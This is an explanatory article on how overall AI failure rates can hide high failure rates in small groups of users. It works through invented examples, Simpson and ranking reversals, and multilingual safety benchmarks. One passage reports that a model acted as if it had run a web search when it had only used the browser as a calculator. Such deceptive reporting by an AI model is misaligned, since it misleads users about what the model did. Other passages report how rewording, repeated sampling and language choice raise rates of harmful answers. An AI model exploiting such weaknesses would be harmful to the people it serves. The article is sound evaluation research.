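# How a Low Overall AI Failure Rate Can Hide High Failure Rates in Small Groups of Users

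## What an overall failure rate averages over

The overall failure rate of an AI model is the fraction of its output, across all users, that is unacceptable under some grading rule. Developers use this rate to compare models, decide whether to release one, and describe the risk that remains after release. Because the rate is an average over all output, the people who use the model most affect it most. A group that makes up half a percent of use can run into failures every day while the overall rate stays close to zero.

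### The terms and the sum

A failure is a response or action that a stated grading rule counts as unacceptable, and the choice of rule can affect the failure rate as much as the choice of model. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, had two small models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, answer the same 90 prompts 100 times each. The prompts came from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark built on risk categories in regulations and policies. When only harmful content counted as a failure, Gemma failed 5.4% of the time and GPT-OSS 1.3%. When answers that complied with requests the model should have refused also counted, the rates rose to 19.5% for Gemma and 1.7% for GPT-OSS. Counting gibberish as well left Gemma's rate unchanged and raised GPT-OSS's to 7.8%. For the same answers, Gemma's failure rate was therefore about 4, 11 or 2.5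 times that of GPT-OSS, depending on the rule.

A rate also needs a unit of counting, which for a chat service is usually a message, a conversation or a user. A group is any subset of use that shares a feature, such as the user's age, the language, the subject or the tool that the model operates. Other terms for a group in the literature are slice, stratum, domain and subpopulation. A group's share is the fraction of all units that belong to it, and the mix is the full set of shares.

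Take an invented service with one million conversations a week and three groups of users that do not overlap.

| Group | Share | Conversations | Group failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 980,000 | 0.05% | 490 |
| B | 1.5% | 15,000 | 1% | 150 |
| C | 0.5% | 5,000 | 10% | 500 |
| Everyone | 100% | 1,000,000 | 0.114% | 1,140 |

The overall rate in the bottom row follows from the rows above it. Each group's failures are its conversations times its failure rate. Adding them up and dividing by all conversations gives

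R = sum of (share × group failure rate)

or, with the numbers put in,

R = 0.98 × 0.05% + 0.015 × 1% + 0.005 × 10% = 0.049% + 0.015% + 0.050% = 0.114%.

This is an identity, so it holds for any model and any way of dividing up the users, provided that every unit falls into exactly one group. The model fails 200 times as often for group C as for group A, and group C has 44% of all the failures, yet it contributes only 0.05 percentage points to R, about the same as A. A test that weighted the three groups equally would give a failure rate of 3.7% for the same model, and the mix of groups in real services changes from month to month.

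Watching R over time doesn't help much either. If A's failure rate doubled to 0.1%, R would rise to about 0.163%. If C's doubled to 20%, R would rise to 0.164%. Someone who sees only R can't tell whether failures rose slightly for nearly everybody or sharply for a few. R can even fall while C's failure rate rises. If A's rate improved to 0.02% and C's worsened to 14%, R would drop to about 0.105%, although C would then have 700 failures a week. Jarvis's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes something similar in practice, in MIT work on models that diagnose disease from chest X-rays. Some models that did better overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs) or with an enlarged heart or central chest.

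### How badly can a small group do?

Usually the table is missing and only R is public, but R still limits how high a group's failure rate can be. The terms for A and B in the sum cannot be negative, so C's term, its share times its rate, can be no larger than R. The same holds for any group, so a group with share w can fail at a rate of up to R/w, or 100% if R/w is higher than that. If R is 0.114% and C has 0.5% of conversations, with nothing known about A or B, the limit for C is 0.114% / 0.5% = 22.8%.

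The same division gives a maximum failure rate of 7.6% for B and 0.116% for A, which is barely above R. An overall rate is therefore good evidence about the majority, but weaker evidence about smaller groups. At a share of 0.114%, it no longer limits a group's failure rate at all, because all 1,140 of the group's conversations could fail without raising the total number of failures. The overall rate also sets no minimum for C, which might never fail.

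C's true failure rate in the example is 10%, well under its limit of 22.8%, because 640 of the failures are in A and B. Knowing that would lower the limit, but 22.8% is the lowest limit that can be calculated from R and w alone, because the grading is yes-or-no. Each conversation scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, so the week consists of 1,140 ones and 998,860 zeros, and all the ones could be in C. If conversations were scored for severity instead, the same average could come from a million slightly flawed conversations. No group would then be much worse off than any other, and the full list of scores would give a lower limit than R/w.

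*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) gives the general result. The highest average loss (a number for how bad an output is) among all subpopulations of at least a given share equals the average loss over the worst tail of that size. *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) expresses the same idea in counts. Among N examples, a group with a share of at least α cannot have a higher average loss than the average of the Nα largest losses. In the invented service, the 5,000 largest losses are 1,140 ones and 3,860 zeros, which average 22.8%. This limit can be calculated without knowing who is in the group. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) relied on this to control, during training, the risk to groups whose membership the data did not record, using only a minimum size for such groups.

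The worst group reaches the 22.8% limit only if it contains every conversation that failed, and such a group would be hard to describe beforehand. Li and colleagues treat this as the most conservative case. If groups must be defined by features such as age or income, the worst case depends on the average loss among people with the same features, and it can be much lower. How much lower depends on which features are used. In their example, a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, errors vary far more across combinations of age and race than across either one alone. R/w is therefore the highest failure rate a group could have, given what is known before anyone looks at the groups, rather than a prediction of the rate they will find.

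Real figures can go through the same division. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 engaged in "calculator hacking", which means using the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The rate in ChatGPT traffic was 35.2 per 100,000, or 0.0352%. A group with 0.5% of that traffic could meet the behavior at a rate of up to 7%, and a group with 0.03% could meet it every time. (Rates that come from a sample carry sampling error as well, which loosens the limit further.)

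The limit applies only to groups that were counted. Williams and colleagues left out business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers who reach the models through the API, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats, employees' own use, conversations with file attachments, and users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They had technical or privacy reasons for some of these exclusions, and they state that their estimates best represent the filtered traffic. But people who work mainly with uploaded documents make up almost none of that traffic, so an overall failure rate calculated from it is compatible with almost any failure rate among them.

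### Messages, conversations and users

The failure rates so far have been per conversation. Suppose now that people in groups A and B hold two conversations a week, with four model replies in each, while people in C hold ten conversations of twenty replies. Group A then has 490,000 users, B has 7,500 and C has 500. Suppose also that a failed conversation contains exactly one failed reply, that a user counts as a failure if they have at least one failed conversation that week, and that failures occur at random within each group. We can then calculate failure rates per reply and per user for the same service with the same faults.

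| Unit | C's share | Overall failure rate | C's failure rate | Limit for C from R/w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message (model's replies) | 2.45% | 0.028% | 0.5% | 1.14% |
| Conversation | 0.5% | 0.114% | 10% | 22.8% |
| User | 0.10% | 0.19% | 65% | 100% |

Heavy users send a large share of the messages but are a tiny share of the users, so C's share shrinks by a factor of about 24 from the top row to the bottom. Its failure rate rises, because a person who has ten conversations in a week, each with a 10% chance of failure, has a 65% chance of at least one failure (1 minus 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times). Counted by user, the overall rate is consistent with any failure rate in C from 0% to 100%, since about 965 users had a failure and C has only 500 people. All three rows are correct, so a developer who wanted a small number could honestly publish 0.028%.

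Published figures show the same spread. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, while 0.01% of messages do. For heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, the estimates are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These shares measure how often such conversations occur, not how often the model handles them badly. But the share is the denominator in R/w, and here it is five to seven times larger when measured by users than by messages. Dividing a failure rate per message by a share of users therefore gives a meaningless number.

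*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) draws on the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which included 15,555 conversations about health. A language model graded each reply from 1 to 7 for safety. Each conversation took the score of its worst reply, and a score of 3 or below counted as high-risk. Depending on the country, 20.6% to 26.3% of health conversations were high-risk, and 51.6% to 61.7% of users had at least one. These percentages are uncertain because the participants were paid volunteers from a crowdsourcing platform and no clinician did the grading, but the gap between the two ways of counting doesn't depend on that.

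Two choices in this design push the figures up. The first is grading each conversation by its worst reply, which gives a long conversation more chances to count as high-risk than a short one. Williams and colleagues graded only the last reply, so their rate excludes failures earlier in the conversation. The second is calculating the rate per user over a long period. The donated histories ran from December 2022 to February 2026, and far more people will get at least one bad answer in three years than in a week.

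### Certain users, certain prompts, or chance

A group's failure rate is also an average, and different patterns of failure could produce the 10% rate in group C. The model might fail 50 of C's 500 users in every conversation, perhaps because it handles their dialect poorly, and never fail the other 450. It might instead give a wrong answer to one particular question that makes up a tenth of C's conversations, whoever asks it. Or every conversation in C might have the same 10% chance of a bad answer. Each pattern produces 500 failures a week. After four weeks, though, the dialect problem would still have affected only 50 users, while random failures would have affected about 493. The first pattern calls for better training on one dialect, the second for a correction to one answer, and the third for a check on all of the model's output.

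It is hard to tell from totals whether failures are concentrated in certain users. Participants in the health study had an average of about 12 health conversations each. If every conversation had carried the same risk of roughly one in five, more than nine in ten participants would have had at least one high-risk conversation, but only slightly more than half did. Some users may well have had a lower risk per conversation, but people also differ in how much they ask, and someone with only two health conversations has fewer chances of having a high-risk one.

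The evidence that failures concentrate in certain prompts is stronger, because a tester can send the same prompt again. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, gave about 225 AIR-BENCH prompts to four models, three times each. On average, 14.4% of the answers failed. If every prompt–model pair had been equally likely to fail, about 63% of pairs would have had no failures in three tries (0.856 cubed), but 81.7% had none. The remaining pairs failed in nearly four out of five tries. The worst model failed 31.9% of the time. If its failures had been spread evenly, about a third of its prompts would have had no failures, but about two-thirds had none, so one bad model does not explain the concentration.

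Broadwater ran this part at temperature zero, which makes a model pick its most likely next word at each step, so the three answers to a prompt were bound to be similar. In a follow-up, *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), Broadwater and Broadwater allowed some randomness and sent 5,694 prompts to two small models five times each, then 150 times each in a separate run.

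| Model | Failure rate, 5 tries | Failure rate, 150 tries | Prompts seen to fail, 5 tries | Prompts seen to fail, 150 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.50% | 7.54% | 771 | 1,554 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.63% | 0.63% | 84 | 290 |

Five tries per prompt were enough to get the overall failure rate right, but they missed about half of the prompts on which Qwen could fail and more than two-thirds of those on which Gemma could. Even after 150 tries per prompt, Qwen had never failed on 4,140 prompts. If every prompt had the same 7.5% chance of failure, practically all of them would have produced at least one failure by then. The automated grader agreed with a human on 80% of the 200 answers they both scored. Over 150 tries, a single grading error is enough to count a harmless prompt as one on which the model can fail, so the counts in the last column may be somewhat high.

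Finally, an overall failure rate averages over chance, since a model given the same words many times very rarely gives an answer unlike all its others. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, worded plainly with no trick to get around the safety training. When each model gave only its single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. When each gave 10,000 random answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Olmo to 17.9%. An everyday question would carry a far smaller risk, but a service that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, would still give one harmful answer a day on average.

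Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues developed a method that needs fewer. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by the original model's probability of writing that exact text, divided by the altered model's probability. For example, a harmful answer that the altered model is a thousand times as likely to write counts as one thousandth of an answer. The estimates matched those from sampling the original model directly, with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders testing closed models can't use it.

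In the same work, another model reworded the requests without changing their meaning, and the probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the probability for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A probability of failure therefore applies only to an exact wording. If people in one group tend to phrase a question in the riskier way, what looks like bad luck in the pooled data is a difference between groups of users.

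## How a change in the mix of users can reverse a comparison

An overall failure rate depends on the mix of users as well as on the model, so a comparison of two overall rates can be misleading even when both rates are correct. This can happen in two ways, which people often confuse. In a Simpson reversal, a new model is better for every group but has a higher overall failure rate because the mix changed between the two measurements. In a ranking reversal, two models are compared on the same mix, and changing that mix changes which model has the lower overall rate. Using the same mix for both models removes a Simpson reversal but not a ranking reversal, because each model is better for some groups.

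### A better model with a higher failure rate

Take the invented service again, with groups A and B merged into a majority, group C as the minority, and new failure rates to keep the sums short. The old model fails in 0.10% of majority conversations and 5% of minority ones. Its replacement fails in 0.08% and 4%. In the same month the service opens in another country, and the minority's share grows from 0.5% to 2%. The overall rate was

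0.995 × 0.10% + 0.005 × 5% = 0.1245%

and is now

0.98 × 0.08% + 0.02 × 4% = 0.1584%.

Out of a million conversations a week, 1,584 now fail, up from 1,245. These totals misleadingly make the new model look about a quarter worse, because the mix of users changed along with the model. We can see this by also calculating the failures for the two combinations that never occurred, the old model with the new users and the new model with the old users.

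| | Old mix (minority 0.5%) | New mix (minority 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.1245% | 0.1980% |
| New model | 0.0996% | 0.1584% |

The new model's failure rate is a fifth lower in each column. The overall rate rose because one model's total mainly reflects the top left cell and the other's mainly reflects the bottom right cell.

No choice of numbers could produce a Simpson reversal within a single column. Under one common mix, the difference between the two overall rates is

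sum of share × (new group rate − old group rate).

If the new model is better in every group, no term in this sum can be positive, so the new model's overall rate is lower whatever the shares are. *Simpson's Paradox* (2021), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a reversal generally requires group membership to be associated with both the outcome and the side of the comparison. Here, minority conversations fail more often and are more common under the new model.

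A reversal also requires the ranges of the two models' group failure rates to overlap. If the new model did better in its worst group than the old model did in its best, no change of mix could make it look worse. The encyclopedia cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009) that put the probability of a reversal in a randomly drawn table at no more than 3%. That figure is not reassuring for AI services, because their failure rates can differ far more between groups than between successive versions of a model. In this example, the minority fails 50 times as often as the majority, while the new model improves on the old by only 20%. The new model's overall failure rate exceeds the old model's 0.1245% once the minority's share passes 1.14%, the solution of 0.08% + w × 3.92% = 0.1245%.

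### Simpson, Blyth and Berkeley

Karl Pearson in 1899 and Udny Yule in 1903 described associations that appear or vanish when tables are combined. The effect is now called Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson's short 1951 paper. In Simpson's example, half the patients recovered both with treatment (20 of 40) and without it (6 of 12). But the treatment did better among men (61% against 57%) and among women (44% against 40%). Most of the treated patients were women, who recovered less often, and most of the untreated ones were men. Combining the two groups therefore made the treatment's advantage disappear, but did not reverse it.

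Blyth called the effect a paradox in 1972 and used it to argue against Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle in decision theory. The principle holds that if you would prefer an option if you knew an event had happened, and also if you knew it had not, you should prefer it when you don't know which is true. Suppose treated patients recover more often than untreated ones in each of two hospitals, but less often when the hospitals' results are combined. You would then bet on a treated patient to recover if you knew the hospital, whichever it was, but on an untreated patient if you didn't.

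The best-known real case is a study by Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) of graduate admissions at Berkeley. The university admitted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants, according to DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions*. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* breaks down the figures for six departments. Women had the higher admission rate in four of them, and the largest gap was 82% to 62%. About half of the men, but only 7% of the women, had applied to the two departments that admitted over 60% of their applicants. Most of the other women applied to departments where admission was much harder for everyone.

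The Berkeley data doesn't quite meet the strict definition, because men did slightly better in two of the six departments. Early COVID-19 data does meet it. Overall, Italy had a higher fatality rate among known cases than China, but China had the higher rate in every age group (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2021, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia).

### Did the model change the mix?

The developer of the invented service can't justify trusting the group figures over the total by arithmetic alone, because the pooled figure is sometimes the right one. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, traces this point to Simpson, who also gave an example with playing cards in which the combined table was the "sensible" one to use. In 1981, Lindley and Novick showed that identical numbers can justify opposite decisions. When the groups are men and women, doctors should use the separate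 figures, because a treatment does not change anyone's gender. When the same numbers describe plants grouped by height, and the plant's variety affects its height, a grower choosing between varieties should use the pooled figures.

Pearl explains the reversal in causal terms. An action that makes an outcome more likely in every group must also make it more likely in the whole population, provided that the action does not change the groups' shares. With this condition added, the sure-thing principle holds despite Blyth's example. To apply the condition, a developer has to ask whether the new model itself changed the mix of users.

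Suppose the service would have opened in the new country even without the release. If the developer had kept the old model, 1,980 conversations a week would have failed. The release prevented 396 of those failures, so the group figures are the right ones for judging it.

Now suppose that the minority came because the new model handles their language better. Without the release, the mix would have stayed the same and 1,245 conversations would have failed. The release therefore added 339 failures a week, and a manager who has to staff a complaints desk should plan for them, even though the new model is better for every group that uses it. The increase includes the release's effect on who uses the model, which the comparison within each group leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same distinction in the Berkeley case. An applicant's gender may influence the choice of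 department, so the pooled gap may be part of the total effect of gender on admission. Someone who suspects a department of discriminating wants only the direct effect, with the department held fixed.

Group figures can mislead when the model influences which group a conversation falls into. The encyclopedia gives an example from American schools, where the average verbal score on the SAT, a college admission test, rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002 but fell among students at every grade level from A+ to C. Schools had become more generous with grades, so the best B students of 1992 would have been A students in 2002, and each grade lost its strongest students to the one above.

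The same could happen to a developer who groups conversations by length. Suppose short conversations fail 0.1% of the time on average and long ones 5%. A new model asks more follow-up questions, which turns some short conversations with a 2% risk of failure into long ones. These conversations are riskier than the short group's average but safer than the long group's, so both groups' failure rates fall even though no conversation has become safer. Grouping by features that are fixed before the model replies, such as the user's age or first language, avoids this problem.

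Comparing users within groups doesn't settle which features should define the groups. Pearl describes a hypothetical study in which students who smoke get better grades, then worse grades once the researcher compares students of the same age, then better ones again after a further adjustment for parents' income. Each added feature can reverse the result, and the researcher can't decide where to stop without knowing what causes what. A developer can avoid most of this problem by running both models in the same weeks and assigning users to them at random. Apart from chance differences, each model then gets the same mix of users on all traits fixed before the assignment, including traits nobody has thought of.

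### Two models that are each better for someone

Random assignment does nothing about a ranking reversal. Suppose the developer is choosing between model P, which fails in 0.05% of majority conversations and 8% of minority ones, and model Q, which fails in 0.10% and 1%. If w is the minority's share, the overall rates are

P: (1 − w) × 0.05% + w × 8% = 0.05% + w × 7.95%

Q: (1 − w) × 0.10% + w × 1% = 0.10% + w × 0.90%.

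The two overall rates are equal when w × 7.05% = 0.05%, so w = 0.05 / 7.05, or about 0.71%. P has the lower overall rate when the minority's share is below that, and Q does when it is above.

The crossing point also has a simple interpretation. Using P instead of Q lowers the failure rate by 0.05 percentage points in the majority and raises it by 7 points in the minority, which is 140 times as much. P therefore comes out ahead only if there are more than 140 majority conversations for each minority one. In general, for two groups,

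crossing share = majority gap / (majority gap + minority gap),

where each gap is the difference between the two models' failure rates in that group. If one model is better in both groups, there is no crossing point. With three or more groups there is no single crossing share, since many different mixes can make the two models equal.

| Minority's share | P, failures per million | Q, failures per million |
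|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 898 | 1,045 |
| 0.71% | 1,064 | 1,064 |
| 2% | 2,090 | 1,180 |

When the minority's share is 0.5%, a developer who goes by the overall rate would choose P and avoid about 148 failures a week. P would produce 498 fewer failures in the majority but 350 more in the minority, whose members would meet failures eight times as often as they would with Q. The choice also depends on knowing the share to within a fraction of a percentage point, and on the unit of counting. In the original example, Group C had 0.5% of conversations but 2.45% of messages, so if the rates for P and Q were failures per message, Q would have the lower overall rate.

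### What reweighting has shown in AI tests

Benchmark designers also choose a mix of questions, and most leaderboards count each question equally. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tested how much rankings depend on that mix, using models from 2023 and earlier such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. They drew 100,000 random sets of weights for the questions in each of four benchmarks and recalculated every model's score. All models got the same weights in each draw, so any swap in rank was a ranking reversal. On ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a passage, the top two models swapped places in about half of the draws. On CNN/Daily Mail, a test of summarizing news articles, there were almost no swaps (under 0.01%).

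The experiment is less informative about changes in the mix of users than it looks, because random weights on single questions mostly cancel out within a group. If 60 of ANLI's 1,200 questions formed a group, the group's total weight would stay between about 3.8% and 6.3% in 95% of draws, whereas the minority in the invented service quadrupled its share. Such weighting is much like drawing a new test set from the same source, so the swaps on ANLI suggest that the top two models were nearly tied. The stable result on CNN/Daily Mail is good evidence that the leader's advantage there was more than luck, but that advantage might not hold after a large shift from one kind of article to another.

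Another test by Ailem and colleagues comes closer to a change of mix. They clustered questions that the same models tended to get right or wrong, then used the clusters to reweight the questions. One version kept only a typical question from each cluster. Across these schemes, some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. Some of the movement in the version with one question per cluster may be noise, because its test set is much smaller.

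In a more recent experiment, the pooled score hid large changes. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small models to avoid gender bias and then tested them for other biases with BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Half of the questions are ambiguous, meaning the passage does not contain enough information to identify the right person, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The other half do contain enough information. After training, all three models made fewer mistakes in every category when the two halves were pooled, but more mistakes on ambiguous questions about physical appearance.

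| Model | Wrong answers, ambiguous | Wrong answers, clear | Wrong answers, pooled | Crossing share of ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 11.2% → 22.3% | 52.7% → 27.5% | 31.3% → 24.9% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.4% → 56.7% | 32.1% → 11.8% | 37.2% → 34.3% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9% → 14.3% | 33.1% → 24.4% | 22.5% → 19.4% | 78% |

The results of Paraschou and colleagues are not an instance of Simpson's paradox under the definition used here, although they describe them that way, because the mix of questions was practically half and half both before and after training, and the failure rates on the two kinds of question moved in opposite directions. A different mix could still have reversed the ranking. The last column applies the crossing-point formula to the published figures and shows that the trained version of Llama would have had the higher pooled failure rate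 if more than about 59% of the questions had been ambiguous. BBQ's designers chose the even split. People who ask a chatbot about someone's character may well leave out the facts that would settle the matter, so the share of ambiguous questions could be higher in real use.

A model that has become more likely to name a person would show this pattern of gains on the clear questions and losses on the ambiguous ones. But the training questions came from the same benchmark as the test questions, so some of the gains may come from familiarity with the format.

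### Fixing the mix

The usual remedy for a Simpson reversal is standardisation, which means choosing one reference mix of users and recomputing each model's overall rate from its group rates under that mix. Each column of the first table in this section is a standardised comparison. The formula is the earlier weighted average, with the reference shares in place of the observed ones. Pearl's "back-door adjustment", which estimates a causal effect from non-randomised data, uses the same formula, so its conditions on the choice of groups apply here too.

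For Berkeley, the University of Pennsylvania page uses all applicants to the six departments as the reference mix. This changes the admission rates from a raw 45% for men and 30% for women to 39% and 43%. Other reference mixes are just as defensible and give different answers, so a standardised figure means little unless its reference mix is stated. Weighting the departments by where the men applied increases the women's lead to seven percentage points, while weighting them by where the women applied removes it, because the department that most favored women then gets little weight.

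Developers can deal with this by reporting a range of overall rates. Suppose the minority's share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2% over the next year. P's overall rate would then be between 0.07% and 0.21%, and Q's between 0.10% and 0.12%, so Q's rate hardly depends on the mix of users. With two groups, the overall rate changes in a straight line as the share changes, so calculating the two ends is enough. If developers also report the crossing point of 0.71%, readers can see when the choice between the models would change. In the Simpson example, the new model is a fifth better than the old one anywhere in the range, so the choice between them doesn't depend on the mix.

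Standardisation can put a lot of weight on very little data. *Omitted Labels Induce Nontransitive Paradoxes in Causality* (Mazaheri, Jain and colleagues, 2023) gives a made-up example with 22 patients. Without treatment, 7 of 10 mild cases recovered and the only severe case did not. With treatment, the only mild case and 3 of 10 severe cases recovered. The pooled recovery rates are 64% without treatment and 36% with it. Weighting mild and severe cases equally changes these to 35% and 65%, so the treatment now looks far better. But the one treated mild case then counts as much as the ten treated severe cases combined. If that patient had not recovered, the treated rate would be 15% and the treatment would look harmful again. A developer who gives extra weight to a small group of users similarly magnifies the sampling error in that group's failure rate, and a group with no data can't be given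 any weight.

Recomputing a rate under a new mix also assumes that each group's rate stays the same. When the minority grows from 0.5% to 2% of conversations, three quarters of its conversations are new, and many may come from people in the new country who speak another dialect or ask about other things. The old 4% rate may not apply to them, so any claim meant to hold after the mix changes requires measuring the rate among these new users.

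## Failure rates by language, subject matter and tool

To measure a group's failure rate, a developer first has to find that group's conversations. This is easiest when the input identifies the group. The language and subject of a message are usually clear, and the system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) may name a tool or an employer. Groups defined by who the user is, such as children or people in a crisis, are harder to find.

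Failures can be concentrated in recognizable groups of users because safety training included few examples of requests like theirs. Habits that a model learned in English may also carry over poorly to other languages, and training may accidentally teach a model to associate a harmless word with bad behavior. These explanations predict which groups should have the highest failure rates, but the measured rates don't always match.

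### English as the least safe language

Much safety training relies on people judging a model's answers, mostly in English. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, cites an estimate by Deng and colleagues (2024) that such training cut harmful outputs by about 45% in languages with plentiful data, but by only 20% in languages with little. This suggests that models would be least safe in languages with little data, such as Swahili and Javanese.

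In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford University tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek in 61 configurations, each a model with particular settings for randomness. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 mostly harmful requests in ten languages, and sent each request ten times in every language to each configuration, which produced 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses and counted any with usable help toward the harm as unsafe. The unsafe share ranged from 2.3% to 28.1% across configurations.

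A percentage like this doesn't show whether the model is weak, the request is hard to handle or the translation is bad. Zhang and colleagues separated these with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and questions' difficulty from the same answer sheets. Here the students are AI models, and a safe response counts as a correct answer:

P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

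The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, large positive numbers approach 100% and large negative ones approach 0%.

| Term | Varies with | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| θ | Model | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | Model and language | How much safer this model is in this language than in English (negative if less safe) |
| β | Request | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
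| γ | Language | How much harder the language makes every request, for every model |
| τ | Request and language | Extra difficulty of this one request in this one language |
| α | Request | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

Suppose a model's safety exceeds a request's difficulty by one unit. With the study's average α of 2.72, the model responds safely about 94% of the time. If the Swahili version of the request has a τ of 1 and nothing else changes, safety and difficulty are equal, and the model responds safely 50% of the time.

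In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. For another language, such as Thai, it is impossible to tell from the data alone whether the language makes all requests slightly harder (γ) or makes many individual requests harder (τ). Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 "anchor" requests whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages, and held their τ close to zero. They tested this procedure on simulated data in which half of the requests differed in difficulty between languages. About 27% of the chosen anchors were unsuitable when the differences resembled those in the real data, and 60% when every difference made the request harder. The division between γ and τ is therefore only approximate, but the main result also appears in the raw rates.

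English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations. These included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's model and two of the five configurations of Anthropic's Claude. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. OpenAI's models often had their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese, as expected. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so 22 overstates the number of independent cases. If each model is counted once, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16.

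English also had the highest unsafe rate when Zhang and colleagues pooled all 61 configurations, although 39 of them had a higher unsafe rate in another language than in English. Grok configurations made up more than a quarter of the total and had the highest failure rates, so the pooled result depends heavily on Grok's share.

Grok could look safe in Bengali merely because it can't help with requests it doesn't understand. To check this, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini to look for responses that showed a failure of understanding, such as requests for a translation. They removed those responses and any that the provider had blocked.

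| Language | Responses showing a failure to understand | Unsafe rate | Unsafe rate after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

For Javanese to match English, about three in ten of the Javanese responses would have to be failures of understanding. The check may have missed some of these failures, because it counted a model as having understood any harmful request it refused, even if it had understood only half of the request. But for the two languages to match, the check would have to have missed most of them.

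Bad translation could also distort the comparison. Native speakers rated all 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali requests and found noticeable problems in 11%. For example, one request about stealing a car had become a question about warming it up. Such errors account for some of the most extreme values of τ, but translation quality explained only about 1% of its overall variation. For Swahili and Javanese, Zhang and colleagues had only automatic translation scores. The native speakers also reviewed 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme values of τ and judged that 12 involved a concept or a way of speaking that doesn't carry over, such as an American identity number.

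Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with XSafety, a benchmark that uses different requests and machine translation. English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight Grok configurations had left that group and eight OpenAI configurations had joined it. This is good evidence that some models are least safe in English, although which models those are depends partly on the requests. Zhang and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest that developers may balance helpfulness and safety differently.

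Breaking failure rates down by language and subject would still miss much of the unevenness. Values of τ tended to be higher for concrete crimes such as theft than for discrimination, and more requests were unusually hard in Javanese and Swahili than in the other languages. But language and type of harm together explained only 8% of the variation in τ, and the rest was specific to particular requests in particular languages.

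### Refusals in four West African languages

Faruna's own benchmark points the other way. It has 14 harmful requests in English and 14 in each of four languages of West Africa, and Faruna put them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026. The model refused about 90% of the requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers. (Faruna also gives a score for the proportion of English refusals lost. The published scores are really differences in percentage points, so Igala's is 0.55 where the stated formula gives 0.61.)

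Zhang and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, and English wasn't its least safe language there either, so the two studies don't conflict about the one model they share. Their failure rates differ widely, though. No Gemini configuration in the Stanford study gave unsafe responses more than 11.8% of the time across the ten languages. In Faruna's test, Gemini failed to refuse between 45% and 65% of the West African requests.

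Part of this gap may be real, because the Stanford study included none of Faruna's four languages. But the design of the benchmark probably widens it. The English requests are blunt, while the others seek similar harm but are framed as history, folklore or fiction. Language and framing therefore change together, and a model that refused less often only because of the framing would show a similar drop. Faruna reports that such framing also made the model comply more often in English, but considers language the main factor. Faruna doesn't give refusal rates for English requests with the same framing, which would help to settle this.

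The grading also tends to overstate compliance in Hausa. Faruna's program identifies refusals by looking for typical English refusal phrases or a response under 20 words, so it counts a long refusal written entirely in Hausa as compliance.

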